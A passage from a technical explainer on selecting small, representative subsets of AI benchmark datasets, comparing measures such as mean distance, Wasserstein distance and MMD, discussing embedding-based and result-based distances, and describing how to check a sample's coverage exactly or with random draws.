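Neither step can increase the mean distance, but the procedure can stop at a poor sample. Starting from {1, 11, 20}, it replaces 20 with 21, the medoid of {20, 21, 60}, which lowers the mean distance from 4.7 to 4.6, and then stops. The best three-item samples, {1, 12, 60} and {1, 13, 60}, have a mean distance of 2.3.

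Vivek and colleagues use Partitioning Around Medoids, an older and more thorough method that needs many more comparisons because it tests swaps between any sample item and any other dataset item. Starting from {1, 11, 21}, it replaces 21 with 60, which lowers the mean distance to 2.5, and then replaces 11 with 12 or 13, which lowers it to 2.3.

An evaluator can also hold some medoids fixed, for example because the model has already run on those items. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), which builds a separate small set for each model, tested this. Fixing some medoids made the estimates slightly worse when the final set was limited to 30 items, because the search had fewer medoids left to choose. It gave better results when the limit was 30 model runs, because the items already run stayed in the set.

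### Facility location

Facility location pursues the same aim with similarities instead of distances. If w(x, s) is the similarity between a dataset item and a sample item, the objective is to maximise

f(S) = Σ max w(x, s), the sum over all dataset items x and the maximum over sample items s

If similarity is a constant minus distance, the sample with the largest f has the smallest mean distance. Yao and colleagues use cosine similarity and set negative values to zero.

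The usual method is greedy. It starts with an empty sample and keeps adding the item that raises f most, until the sample has n items. In the ten-point example, with 60 minus the distance as the similarity, it first picks 11 (tied with 12), which has the smallest total distance to everything else. It then picks 60, which reduces the total distance by 49, and then 1, which reduces it by 28. The sample {1, 11, 60} has a mean distance of 2.5, close to the best possible 2.3. Farthest-first selection also picks 60 early. The greedy method does so because, in this example, adding 60 reduces the total distance more than adding an item from any group would, which would not be true in a dataset with larger groups.

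Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible f. Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978 for every objective with two properties: adding an item never lowers it, and an item adds no more to a larger sample than to a smaller sample contained in it. Facility location has both properties, because a new item raises f only through the dataset items that are more similar to it than to anything already in the sample.

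At any stage of the greedy selection, adding all n items of the best sample would close the gap between the current f and the best f. Their combined gain is at most the sum of their separate gains, so at least one of them would close at least 1/n of the gap on its own. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that item, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap. After n steps, at most (1 − 1/n)^n of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

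Greedy selection's guarantee is weaker for distance than for similarity. Suppose similarities run from 0 to 1 and the best sample has an average similarity of 0.95. Greedy selection is then guaranteed to reach only 0.60. If distance is one minus similarity, the best sample has a mean distance of 0.05, while the guarantee allows 0.40, eight times as much.

### Why similarity matrices are made sparse

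Yao and colleagues found that f saturates if they use all the similarities. Any two texts tend to have some similarity, so one well-placed prompt is already similar to most of the collection to some degree, and the first few picks capture nearly all of the attainable f. Later gains are smaller by several orders of magnitude, which leaves only tiny differences to guide the later picks. Storing all the similarities also takes a lot of memory, since their 61,498 prompts have about 3.8 billion pairwise similarities.

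Yao and colleagues therefore keep only the largest similarities in each row of the matrix and set the rest to zero. The number kept is c × N/n, rounded up, where the evaluator chooses c. With c = 1 and a sample of 200, that is 308 similarities per prompt, or about 19 million in total. If c is too small, each candidate has nonzero similarity to only a handful of prompts and these groups rarely overlap, so every candidate adds nearly the same gain and the order of selection is largely arbitrary. Saturation returns if c is too large. They tuned c on the results of 12 models, so their method used some past scores.

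Discarding small similarities also limits the effect of remote items, because an item with no retained similarity to the sample adds nothing to f, however remote it is. In the ten-point example, if every distance above 5 counts as 5, the average is 1.2 for {1, 11, 20} and 1.8 for {1, 13, 60}, the opposite of the order by plain mean distance. With a sparse matrix, the evaluator therefore doesn't need to set an explicit outlier share, but also doesn't decide how many outliers are tolerated.

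### Wasserstein distance

Mean distance, like the covering radius, does not change if the evaluator gives the sample items the wrong weights. The Wasserstein distance does. It is the cost of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Imagine that each dataset item holds 1/N of a pile of sand, and each sample item s must end up with a share w(s). A plan P states how much sand goes from each dataset item x to each sample item s, and

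W = min Σ P(x, s) × d(x, s), over all plans that meet these requirements

This is the version of order 1. The version of order 2 uses squared distances and takes the square root of the total.

With equal weights, each item of {1, 11, 20} must receive a third of all the sand. The cells hold 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the middle cell has too much. The plan with the smallest average distance sends a third of the sand at 10 to 1 instead of 11, a distance of 9 instead of 1, and a third of the sand at 13 to 20 instead of 11, a distance of 7 instead of 2. These changes add 0.27 and 0.17 to the average distance, raising it from 4.7 to 5.13.

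If the weights can be chosen freely, the best plan sends all the sand from each dataset item to its nearest sample item. Sand can't travel less than that, so the smallest possible average distance is the mean distance from a dataset item to its nearest sample item. The amounts that arrive are the cell weights. *Sample complexity of optimal transport barycenters with discrete support* (2025) records this as a well-known fact, and *Dataset Distillation as Pushforward Optimal Quantization* (2025) proves that cell weights are also the best ones when distances are squared.

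The measure should therefore match how the score is weighted. Mean distance measures how close the cell-weighted sample is to the dataset, and the equal-weight Wasserstein distance does the same for the unweighted sample. If A and B in the opening example are 100 apart, the equal-weight plan moves 49% of the sand from A's side to B's, which gives a distance of about 49. With cell weights, the distance is practically zero.

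On a line, matching the two distributions in order from left to right gives the Wasserstein distance. With embeddings, computing it requires linear programming, which is slow for large datasets. A common shortcut, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects all the points onto many lines and averages the distances computed on them. *Bridging the climate to energy data gap* (2026) uses it to pick a few years of weather that represent a longer record.

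Optimising a sample for Wasserstein distance may not improve much on random sampling. According to *Optimality of empirical measures as quantizers* (2025), the distance for a random sample of n points is in many cases within a constant factor of the smallest that any n points can achieve, though in some cases it is far worse. Even the smallest achievable distance falls slowly in high dimensions. For data spread over d dimensions, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so the number of points needed to reach a given average distance still grows rapidly with d, as it does for a cover.

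### Leaving some mass unmatched

The item at 60 accounts for 4.0 of the 5.13 because all of its sand must be moved. A partial Wasserstein distance allows a share α of the dataset to stay unmatched. With α = 0.1, the best plan leaves out the item at 60. Each item of {1, 11, 20} may still receive at most a third of the sand, and the distance falls from 5.13 to 1.03. With free weights it falls from 4.7 to 0.7, which is the area under the radius–share curve up to 90%. This is the average-distance counterpart of the partial cover and has the same weakness, since the unmatched sand may belong to a rare group.

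Kawano, Koide and Otaki (2021), in *Partial Wasserstein Covering*, relax the matching requirement on the other side. They look for driving scenes that are common in real use but scarce in the developers' dataset. All the sand from the real scenes has to move, but it need not fill the developers' scenes. The ordinary Wasserstein distance would also count regions where the developers have more than enough scenes, which need no attention. They prove that finding the best scenes to add is NP-hard and that greedy selection has the same 63% guarantee as for facility location. Because each greedy step requires solving many linear programs, they also develop faster approximations.

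Their relaxation also links the equal-weight Wasserstein distance to mean distance. If each sample item can receive at most a share c of the sand, then at c = 1/n every item must receive exactly 1/n, which gives the equal-weight distance. Once c is at least the share of the largest cell, which is 0.4 for {1, 11, 20}, all the sand can go to its nearest sample item, which gives the mean distance. Values in between limit how much a single item may count.

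### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities and needs no plan for moving anything. It starts from a kernel k, which is a similarity function that meets certain mathematical conditions. For an unweighted sample,

MMD² = (average k within the sample) + (average k within the dataset) − 2 × (average k between sample and dataset)

Each average runs over all pairs. The MMD is small if the sample items are typically as similar to the dataset items as the dataset items are to one another. A sample full of near-copies has a high average similarity between its own items, which raises the MMD. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) use the MMD to check samples chosen to cover the dataset. They argue that a sample can have an item near every cluster centre and still under-represent common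 attributes, such as the overall distribution of colours in a set of images.

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. If the similarity of two points on a line is their product, MMD is the difference between the two averages. The ten points and the sample {12, 13, 20} both average 15, so the MMD is 0 even though the sample has nothing near 0, 1, 2 or 60. Gini and Galvani's districts failed in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using a characteristic kernel, for which MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

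In *ICLHerd* (2026), which selects training data for language models, the preferred kernel for embeddings grows exponentially with cosine similarity, at a rate set by one parameter. At low values of this parameter, every pair of texts contributes something, so the comparison is between broad averages, while at high values only the most similar texts matter.

*A Bayesian Approach to Low-Discrepancy Subset Selection* (2026) proves that finding the sample with the smallest MMD is NP-hard in general. *ICLHerd* uses herding, a greedy method that favours items similar to the dataset as a whole and unlike those it has already picked.

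Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, choose tasks for testing agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. They minimise the energy distance, which is the squared MMD with negative distance as the kernel:

2 × (average distance between sample and dataset) − (average distance within the sample) − (average distance within the dataset)

One method starts from 100 samples, swaps one task at a time in each until the energy distance stops falling, and keeps the sample with the lowest distance. Two tasks are close if earlier agents had similar results on them, so this is again not an input distance. The smallest samples that reliably preserved the ranking of agents had 50 of the 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, but 52 of the 63 in its successor.

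*Quantization Of Probability Measures In Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distance* (2025) gives a formula for the weights that minimise MMD for a fixed sample, which differ from the cell weights. With the kernel e^(−distance/10), the best weights for {1, 11, 20} are about 0.29, 0.36 and 0.22, while the cell weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The formula splits the contribution of an item such as 13 between its neighbours at 11 and 20, and the item at 60 is so far away that it adds almost nothing to any weight. The weights therefore total only about 0.86, unless the evaluator requires them to total 1.

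### Equal shares in every region

An ε-approximation compares proportions directly. The evaluator chooses a family of regions, and the sample is an ε-approximation of the dataset if, for every region R in the family,

|share of the dataset in R − share of the sample in R| ≤ ε

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) traces the idea to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. For points on a line, the usual family is all intervals. For the sample {1, 11, 20}, the proportions differ most on the interval from 1 to 20, which contains seven of the ten dataset items and all three sample items, so ε is 0.3. With intervals, every quantile of the sample is within ε of the same quantile of the dataset, measured in rank. For example, when ε is small, the sample's median is near the middle of the dataset's order.

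An evaluator can use topics, sources or lengths as regions, since text embeddings have no natural intervals. For the Portuguese posts, the regions can be the four countries. The dataset is 90% from Brazil, 6% from Portugal, 3% from Angola and 1% from Mozambique, and the corresponding shares in the proportional sample of 20 are 90%, 5%, 5% and 0%. No share differs by more than 2 percentage points, so the sample is an ε-approximation with ε = 0.02, even though it has no post from Mozambique. An ε-approximation can miss any group whose share of the dataset is at most ε. The covering sample, with five posts per country, is an ε-approximation only if ε is at least 0.65, because a quarter of its posts are from Brazil.

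A larger family of regions makes the requirement stricter and sometimes impossible to meet. If every set of items counts as a region, one region consists of everything outside the sample. In a sample of 280 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, that region contains almost 98% of the dataset and none of the sample. How informative an ε-approximation is therefore depends on which regions the family includes.

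### Where the measures disagree

The table shows each measure for the two samples from the ten-point example. The last column repeats {1, 11, 20} with the item at 60 moved to 600. Energy distance, MMD and the largest gap in share use equal weights.

| Measure | {1, 11, 20} | {1, 13, 60} | {1, 11, 20}, with 60 moved to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering radius | 40 | 8 | 580 |
| Mean distance | 4.7 | 2.3 | 58.7 |
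| Wasserstein distance, equal weights | 5.13 | 10.47 | 59.13 |
| Energy distance | 1.02 | 4.58 | 11.82 |
| MMD with kernel e^(−distance/10) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Largest gap in share over all intervals | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The sample {1, 13, 60} is closer to the dataset in covering radius and mean distance, but {1, 11, 20} is closer on every measure that uses equal weights. This is because an unweighted score on {1, 13, 60} gives a third of its weight to the item at 60, which makes up only a tenth of the dataset. Using the cell weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 reduces that sample's Wasserstein distance from 10.47 to 2.3. An evaluator who plans to report the unweighted score therefore has good reason to choose {1, 11, 20}. There is a case for {1, 13, 60} if the evaluator plans to report the cell-weighted score and the item at 60 matters enough to justify a third of the model runs.

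The last column shows how measures of distance differ from measures of proportion. Moving one item ten times as far out multiplies the mean distance by more than 12, but the largest gap in share stays the same because the item is still a tenth of the dataset and to the right of everything else. MMD with this kernel also barely changes, because the similarity at a distance of 40 is already 0.02 and can hardly fall further. MMD can therefore be low even when a few items are nothing like the sample, and a sample with a low mean distance can still give badly wrong proportions if the evaluator reports the unweighted score.

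## What the distance between two inputs measures

Whether a sample is close to a dataset depends on how distance is measured. The ten-point example used numbers on a line, so the gap between them was the obvious choice. Exam questions have no obvious distance, and two questions can be close under one reasonable distance but far apart under another. In this table, the edits are the single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the first question into the second.

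| First question | Second question | Edits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 a prime number? | Is 97 a prime number? | 1 | No (it is 7 × 13); yes |
| Which of these animals is a mammal? | Which of these animals is not a mammal? | 4 | Different |
| What is 15% of 80? | A shirt costs $80 and is discounted by 15%. How many dollars does the buyer save? | At least 63 | 12; 12 |

By this count, the first two pairs are close and the third is far apart. A distance based on the skill each question tests would put the third pair close together, since both questions need the same calculation.

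One question can stand in for another if the model gets the same score on both, even when their correct answers differ. For example, 91 is composite and 97 is prime, but a model that can factorise small numbers classifies both correctly. A model that calls a number prime whenever 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it is right about 97 and wrong about 91, so a sample that uses 97 to represent 91 misses the failure. Ideally, the distance between two inputs would be small exactly when the new model's scores on them agree, but measuring that requires running the model on every input, so every distance below is a substitute for it.

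### Pixels and characters

The distances that take the least computation compare the raw inputs without using another model. For two images of the same size, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. This distance doesn't account for what the images show. Suppose a black-and-white image contains a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, which gives a distance of √40, or about 6.3. Deleting the line changes only 20 pixels, which gives a distance of about 4.5, so the blank image is closer to the original than the image with the shifted line is.

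The edit distance is the count of edits in the table. The standard method for computing it fills in a grid with one cell for every pair of characters, so comparing two 1,000-character questions takes about a million steps. Edit distance is good for finding copies with small changes but has little use beyond that, because a reworded question and an unrelated one can both be hundreds of edits away from the original.

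### Embeddings and small edits

Embeddings are supposed to solve the rewording problem. The evaluator has to run an embedding model once per item, which takes little compute. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) embedded 2,987 prompts with three large models, in two versions each, in 53 minutes on two graphics processors. Smaller embedding models accept only about 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so the researchers split longer prompts and averaged the embeddings of the parts.

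An embedding ignores whatever the embedding model fails to preserve, and that often includes the small edits that reverse a text's meaning.

The distance between two embeddings can be a poor guide to how close two measurements are. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on phrases such as "2.5 meters". In both of the models it examined most closely, "2.5 meters" is closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look alike on the page. In a test of which of two measurements is nearer to a third, the 24 models were right 68% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes a clear trend towards embeddings with more coordinates, but the tested models had between 384 and 4,096, and neither the number of coordinates nor the model family made much difference. Giving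 some coordinates more weight than others barely helped.

Embedding distance also captures numbers poorly when they appear in full sentences. Deng, Duan and colleagues (*Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, 2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

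*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found that the embeddings it tested carry some information about negation, but that differences in wording usually outweigh it. An instruction to withhold a study drug had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold". Frias also tested 20 instructions on nine set-ups of embedding models, and in all 180 comparisons, reversing the instruction moved the embedding less than faithfully rewording it. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the rewordings kept almost none. When Frias matched the two for shared wording, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. With this matching, the best two set-ups gave a random rewording a higher similarity than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition.

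Adding "not" to a sentence can even raise its similarity to another sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

What the distance measures matters most for an evaluation sample when the dataset is full of near-identical templates. Two school mathematics problems with the same story but different numbers will be a small distance apart. That is misleading if the model's success depends on the size of the numbers rather than on understanding the story.

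### Distances from earlier models' results

Some methods compare items by how earlier models did on them rather than by their text, so they need those models' results on the whole dataset. Most of these methods don't require running the new model.

Anchor Points, the method of Vivek and colleagues, compares two items by the correlation between earlier models' confidence on them, so it ignores differences in difficulty. Suppose three models have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one item and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. The correlation is perfect, so the distance is 0, even though each model is 0.6 less confident on the second item. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up these differences to give 1.8. The Manhattan distance also works for right-or-wrong results, where correlation is undefined for any item that every earlier model got right.

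Item response theory, a method from educational testing, summarises those results in a few numbers per item. In its common two-parameter form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a says how sharply the chance rises with ability. Items with similar a and b count as close, so a history question and an algebra question can be at distance 0. Versions with several kinds of ability can separate them. The cost is in the fitting. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, note that one well-known set of reduced benchmarks, tinyBenchmarks, relied on results from 319 models, and that later researchers considered about 300 too few.

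With few earlier models, right-or-wrong results cannot tell items apart. Ten models can produce only 2^10 = 1,024 different patterns of right and wrong, so MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions would average at least 11 to a pattern, all at distance 0 from one another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, get more out of ten models by using their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it answers. Their method, RepCore, works as follows:

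1. Run the ten models on the whole dataset. For each item, save the hidden state at the end of the answer and whether the answer was right.
2. Train a small network that reduces every model's hidden states to 32 numbers from which a simple classifier can predict whether the answer was right.
3. Average each item's 32 numbers over the ten models, and compare items by cosine similarity.

With 20 items from GSM8K, RepCore's estimates differed from the full score by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for random samples and 13.4 for Anchor Points. Part of RepCore's advantage may come from its final step, a regression that predicts the results on the remaining items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure. RepCore also needs access to the models' internals, which commercial developers rarely give.

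Two other methods need less history. Bean and colleagues have a language model rate every item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. This works on a new dataset but takes 16 model calls per item, and it would probably put the two 15% questions close together. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) runs a single model on the dataset and describes each item by the neurons it activates.

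### Metrics and mere dissimilarities

A distance is a metric if it is zero only between identical items, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. A measure that breaks one of these rules is only a dissimilarity. Edit distance and the Euclidean distance between images are metrics, but one minus the cosine similarity is not, because it breaks the triangle inequality for the texts at 0, 45 and 90 degrees.

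An evaluator can find the nearest sample items, form cells, count the covered share, and compute the mean distance with any dissimilarity, even one that violates the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality is necessary for the factor-of-2 guarantee for farthest-first selection, the lower bound on the best possible radius that follows from that guarantee, and the factor-of-3 guarantee for the method that picks crowded balls first.

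For embeddings scaled to length 1, there is an easy way out, because

Euclidean distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

The Euclidean distance is a metric, and it ranks pairs in the same order as one minus the cosine similarity, so farthest-first selection picks the same items with either. The radius of that selection is at most twice the best possible in Euclidean distance, and at most four times the best possible in one minus cosine similarity, because squaring the distance squares the factor. The sample with the smallest mean distance can differ between the two measures, because taking square roots changes how much a few large distances count.

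### Why a radius doesn't carry over

The formula also converts radii, so a radius of 0.3 in one minus cosine similarity is √0.6, or about 0.77, in Euclidean distance. No such formula converts radii between two embedding models. Unrelated texts might typically have a cosine similarity of 0.2 in one model and 0.7 in another, so a radius of 0.3 would exclude most unrelated texts in the first model but include many of them in the second.

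Kjorvezir and colleagues deal with this by stating the radius as a percentile of the distances between pairs of items. In the ten-point example, 9 of the 45 pairs are at most 2 apart, so a radius of 2 is the 20th percentile. This puts different distances on a common scale, but it makes the radius depend on the dataset. Adding 90 near-copies of the item at 1 makes about 83% of all pairs near-copies of each other, so the 20th percentile drops almost to zero.

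Another problem is that distances bunch together in high dimensions. Suppose every coordinate of every item is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. In two dimensions, the distance between two items averages about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 300 dimensions, the average is about 24.5, but the standard deviation is still only about 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with points in 300 dimensions, where no two are within 20 of each other and most are about 25 apart. With data like this, a radius of 20 covers almost nothing outside the sample, while a radius of 27 lets a single typical item cover nearly everything. The radius needed to cover the dataset therefore hardly depends on which items are in the sample.

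Bunching also produces hubs, items that are the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to them in any useful sense. A hub in the sample would get a huge cell and a huge weight.

Distance is more useful for real embeddings than for random points, since embeddings probably vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) summarises the classic analysis from 1999, which found that neighbours stay meaningful if the data forms clusters. Even then, distance only identifies the nearest cluster, because all the members of that cluster are about equally far from the input. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that the contrast between near and far can shrink towards zero while the nearest neighbour is still very likely the right one. Bunched distances are therefore a reason to test a distance measure, but not enough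 reason to reject it.

### Six embeddings, three distances, six thresholds

Kjorvezir and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They used four benchmarks (GPQA, IFEval, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, with 446 to 1,000 prompts each) and existing results from 66 models. They tested 2,558 configurations, varying the embedding model, the distance (cosine, correlation or standardised Euclidean), the threshold and the algorithm, of which there were four. The standardised Euclidean distance divides each coordinate's difference by that coordinate's spread across the dataset.

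Their method links any two prompts that are no farther apart than the threshold, then looks for a maximum independent set, the largest possible set of prompts with no links between them. With a threshold of 2, one such set in the ten-point example is {0, 10, 13, 20, 60}. Every omitted item must be within the threshold of a chosen one, or it could have been added to the set, so the sample is a full cover with no outliers. It isn't the smallest cover, because the four items {1, 11, 20, 60} also cover everything within 2.

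The threshold had by far the largest effect. These are averages over all the other choices:

| Threshold (percentile of pair distances) | Sample size | Rank correlation with the full results |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 231 | 0.978 |
| 20th | 154 | 0.967 |
| 50th | 68 | 0.920 |
| 80th | 28 | 0.815 |
| 90th | 17 | 0.750 |
| 95th | 11 | 0.672 |

The choice of embedding model and distance measure mattered less. Average correlations ranged from 0.790 for a small embedding model with correlation distance to 0.921 for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with standardised Euclidean distance. Switching Qwen3-8B from cosine to standardised Euclidean distance raised the correlation from 0.860 to 0.921, but the same switch did not raise it for three of the other five models.

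Sample size probably explains some of this difference. At the 20th percentile, the study's recommended Qwen3-8B configuration keeps 932 prompts across the four benchmarks, while the average configuration keeps about 615. So using a percentile doesn't make radii fully comparable either, because the same percentile can require a much larger sample under one distance than under another.

At equal sample size, the choice of distance brought little benefit. The recommended configuration had an average correlation of 0.983 at the 20th percentile, against 0.986 for random samples. Its scores were also less accurate, with average errors of 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points depending on the benchmark, against 1.5 to 3.0 for random samples. Anchor Points had a slightly lower correlation than both on models it had not used. Spreading the sample out changes its proportions. Mathematics falls from 12.5% of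 MMLU-Pro to 5.6% of the sample, and biology rises from 5.9% to 12.3%. Cell weights might correct some of this, but the study uses unweighted averages.

### Setting the radius from earlier results

If earlier models' results exist, an evaluator can use them to choose a radius that means something:

1. Compute the distance between many pairs of items.
2. For each pair, find the share of earlier models that scored both items alike.
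3. Plot the average agreement against distance.
4. Choose the lowest acceptable agreement, and read off the distance at which the curve falls below it.

Suppose agreement is 97% for pairs within 0.1 of each other, 93% for pairs between 0.1 and 0.2, and 84% for pairs between 0.2 and 0.3. An evaluator who wants at least 90% would set the radius at 0.2. The plot also needs a baseline, because even unrelated items often get the same result by chance. A model that is right on 80% of items gets the same result on two random items 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If close pairs agree no more often than that, the distance doesn't help predict whether two items will get the same result.

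Kjorvezir and colleagues' results come close to such a plot. They paired each omitted prompt with its nearest chosen prompt and counted how many of the 66 models had the same outcome on both. From the tightest threshold to the loosest, agreement fell from 65.6% to 63.8% on MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 56.1% on GPQA, and from 63.4% to 60.8% on Omni-MATH. Agreement changed little with the threshold, and an evaluator who wanted 90% agreement would find no usable radius among these thresholds.

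They also replaced each nearest prompt with a random one of the same category and difficulty. At the 20th percentile, agreement on MMLU-Pro was 64.0% with the replacements and 64.2% with the real neighbours. The embeddings had captured topic and some difficulty, but nothing else that helped predict whether a model would get both prompts right. A sample can still give a decent average under these conditions, because wrong guesses in the model's favour cancel wrong guesses against it, but the closeness of individual items then contributes little to the average's accuracy.

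If the distance is built from earlier results, the plot is circular unless the evaluator makes it with different models. For right-or-wrong results, the Manhattan distance divided by the number of models is exactly the share of models that get one input right and the other wrong. With the same models, the plot would therefore be a straight line whatever the data.

Reading a radius off the plot assumes that the new model's agreement falls with distance in the same way as the earlier models' did. This may not hold for a model that saw some of the questions during training, since it might answer a memorised question correctly and get a near-copy wrong. It may also not hold for a model with a new weakness, such as mishandling negation when the earlier models did not.

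*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* provides some direct evidence of a mismatch between models. It grouped the items of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by the results of one set of models. The average distance from an item to the centre of its group was 10.09 when measured by those results, and 12.48, or 24% more, when measured by the results of other models. Some increase was inevitable, because the centres were chosen to suit the first set. The comparison also requires sets of similar size, since a distance that adds up differences grows with the number of models. But the models were split at random, so the two sets were not systematically different. Models released later, with different training, could well differ more.

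The method's remedy is to run the new model on ten items first, find the earlier models with the most similar results on those items, and rebuild the distance from those models alone. An evaluator who prefers a fixed sample can at least draw the plot from the older models and check it against the newest ones available. If agreement at the chosen radius is clearly lower for the newest models, the radius is already too large for the next model.

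## How to check that a sample is close to its dataset

Once an evaluator has chosen a distance and a radius, checking a sample mostly involves counting. The check uses only the inputs, so anyone with the dataset and the list of sample items can repeat it.

### The exact check

If the evaluator can read the whole dataset, the check involves no statistical uncertainty:

1. Before computing anything, write down the distance (including the exact embedding model), the target radius r and the outlier share α.
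2. For each dataset item, compute the distance to every sample item and keep the smallest.
3. Sort these N distances, set aside the αN largest (rounding αN down), and report the largest that remains. This is the radius at outlier share α, and the sample passes if it is no larger than r.
4. Report the mean of all N distances.
5. List the items that are farther than r from every sample item.

In the ten-point example, the sample {1, 11, 20} passes with a target radius of 3 and an outlier share of 10%, and only the item at 60 is uncovered.

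The list is worth reading because it may include some corrupted or misfiled items, though many of the others will be ordinary questions that the sample happens to miss. Sugiyama and Borgwardt, in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, use the same calculation to find suspect data. They draw 20 items at random and score every item by its distance to the nearest of the 20. Over 16 datasets with labelled outliers, the average precision was 0.53 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.45 for a standard method that searches the whole dataset for each item's neighbours.

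The check computes N × n distances, one for each pair of a dataset item and a sample item, and each distance takes about as many multiplications as the embedding has coordinates. With a million dataset items, 1,000 sample items and 1,000 coordinates, that is 10^12 multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Sugiyama and Borgwardt scored 5.7 million records, each with seven numbers, in about four seconds on an ordinary processor. Memory is rarely a problem, because the program can read the dataset one item at a time and keep only the sample and one distance per dataset item in memory.

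For very large datasets, approximate nearest-neighbour libraries save time by comparing each item with only the most promising sample items, so they sometimes return the second or third nearest instead of the nearest. The result is still the distance to a real sample item, so it can't be smaller than the true minimum. The radius, the mean distance and the number of uncovered items can therefore be too high but never too low. Any item the search finds within r of the sample is covered, so an evaluator who wants the exact count needs to run the slow search only on the rest. These guarantees hold only if the library computes distances from the full embeddings. Some libraries compress the embeddings to save memory, which can make a distance too small.

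Sample items are at distance 0 from themselves, so a sample that makes up much of its dataset looks closer to the rest of the dataset than it is. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, so it covers 13% of them even at a radius of 0. If it left 5% of all the tasks uncovered, those would be 5.8% of the tasks outside the sample. When the difference is this large, the evaluator should report both percentages.

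### Checking with random draws

Some datasets are too large to scan, and others are too restricted. A company might let an outside evaluator read only a few hundred of its logged user requests, for example. The evaluator can then estimate the outlier share from random draws:

1. Fix the sample, the distance, the radius r and the number of draws m.
2. Draw m items at random from the whole dataset.
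3. Count the draws that are farther than r from every sample item, and call this number x.
4. Compute an upper limit u on the outlier share.

For 95% confidence, u is the outlier share at which the chance of x or fewer uncovered draws is exactly 5%:

Σ C(m, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(m − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m draws. If the true share were larger than u, the chance of seeing x or fewer uncovered draws would be below 5%. Statistical software can compute u directly as a quantile of the beta distribution, Beta⁻¹(0.95; x + 1, m − x). *RubricWorld* (2026) uses limits in this form to decide whether to accept changes to a grading rubric. The formula assumes independent draws. If the evaluator never draws the same item twice, the limit is slightly higher than necessary.

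With no uncovered draws, the equation reduces to (1 − u)^m = 0.05, so

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical studies in which no patient has had a particular side effect. For 300 draws, the limit is 0.99%. Doctors also use the shortcut 3/m, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend for more than 30 patients. With 6 uncovered items in 300 draws, the limit is 3.9%, almost twice the observed 2%.

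| Draws | Upper limit if none are uncovered | Upper limit if 2% are uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan the size of a study. To show with 95% confidence that the outlier share is at most 2%, an evaluator needs 149 draws with none uncovered. But a plan that allows no uncovered draws will usually fail even a good sample. If the true outlier share is 1%, all 149 draws will be covered only 22% of the time. Making more draws and allowing some to be uncovered works better. With 300 draws and α = 5%, the sample passes with up to 8 uncovered draws, and a sample with a true outlier share of 2% passes about 85% of the time.

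The evaluator can also use the draws to set the radius, as long as they fix the rule in advance. For example, the rule could be to report the ninth-largest of the 300 distances. Eight draws are then farther from the sample than this radius, so with 95% confidence at most 5% of the dataset lies beyond it.

### Why random draws can't certify the largest distance

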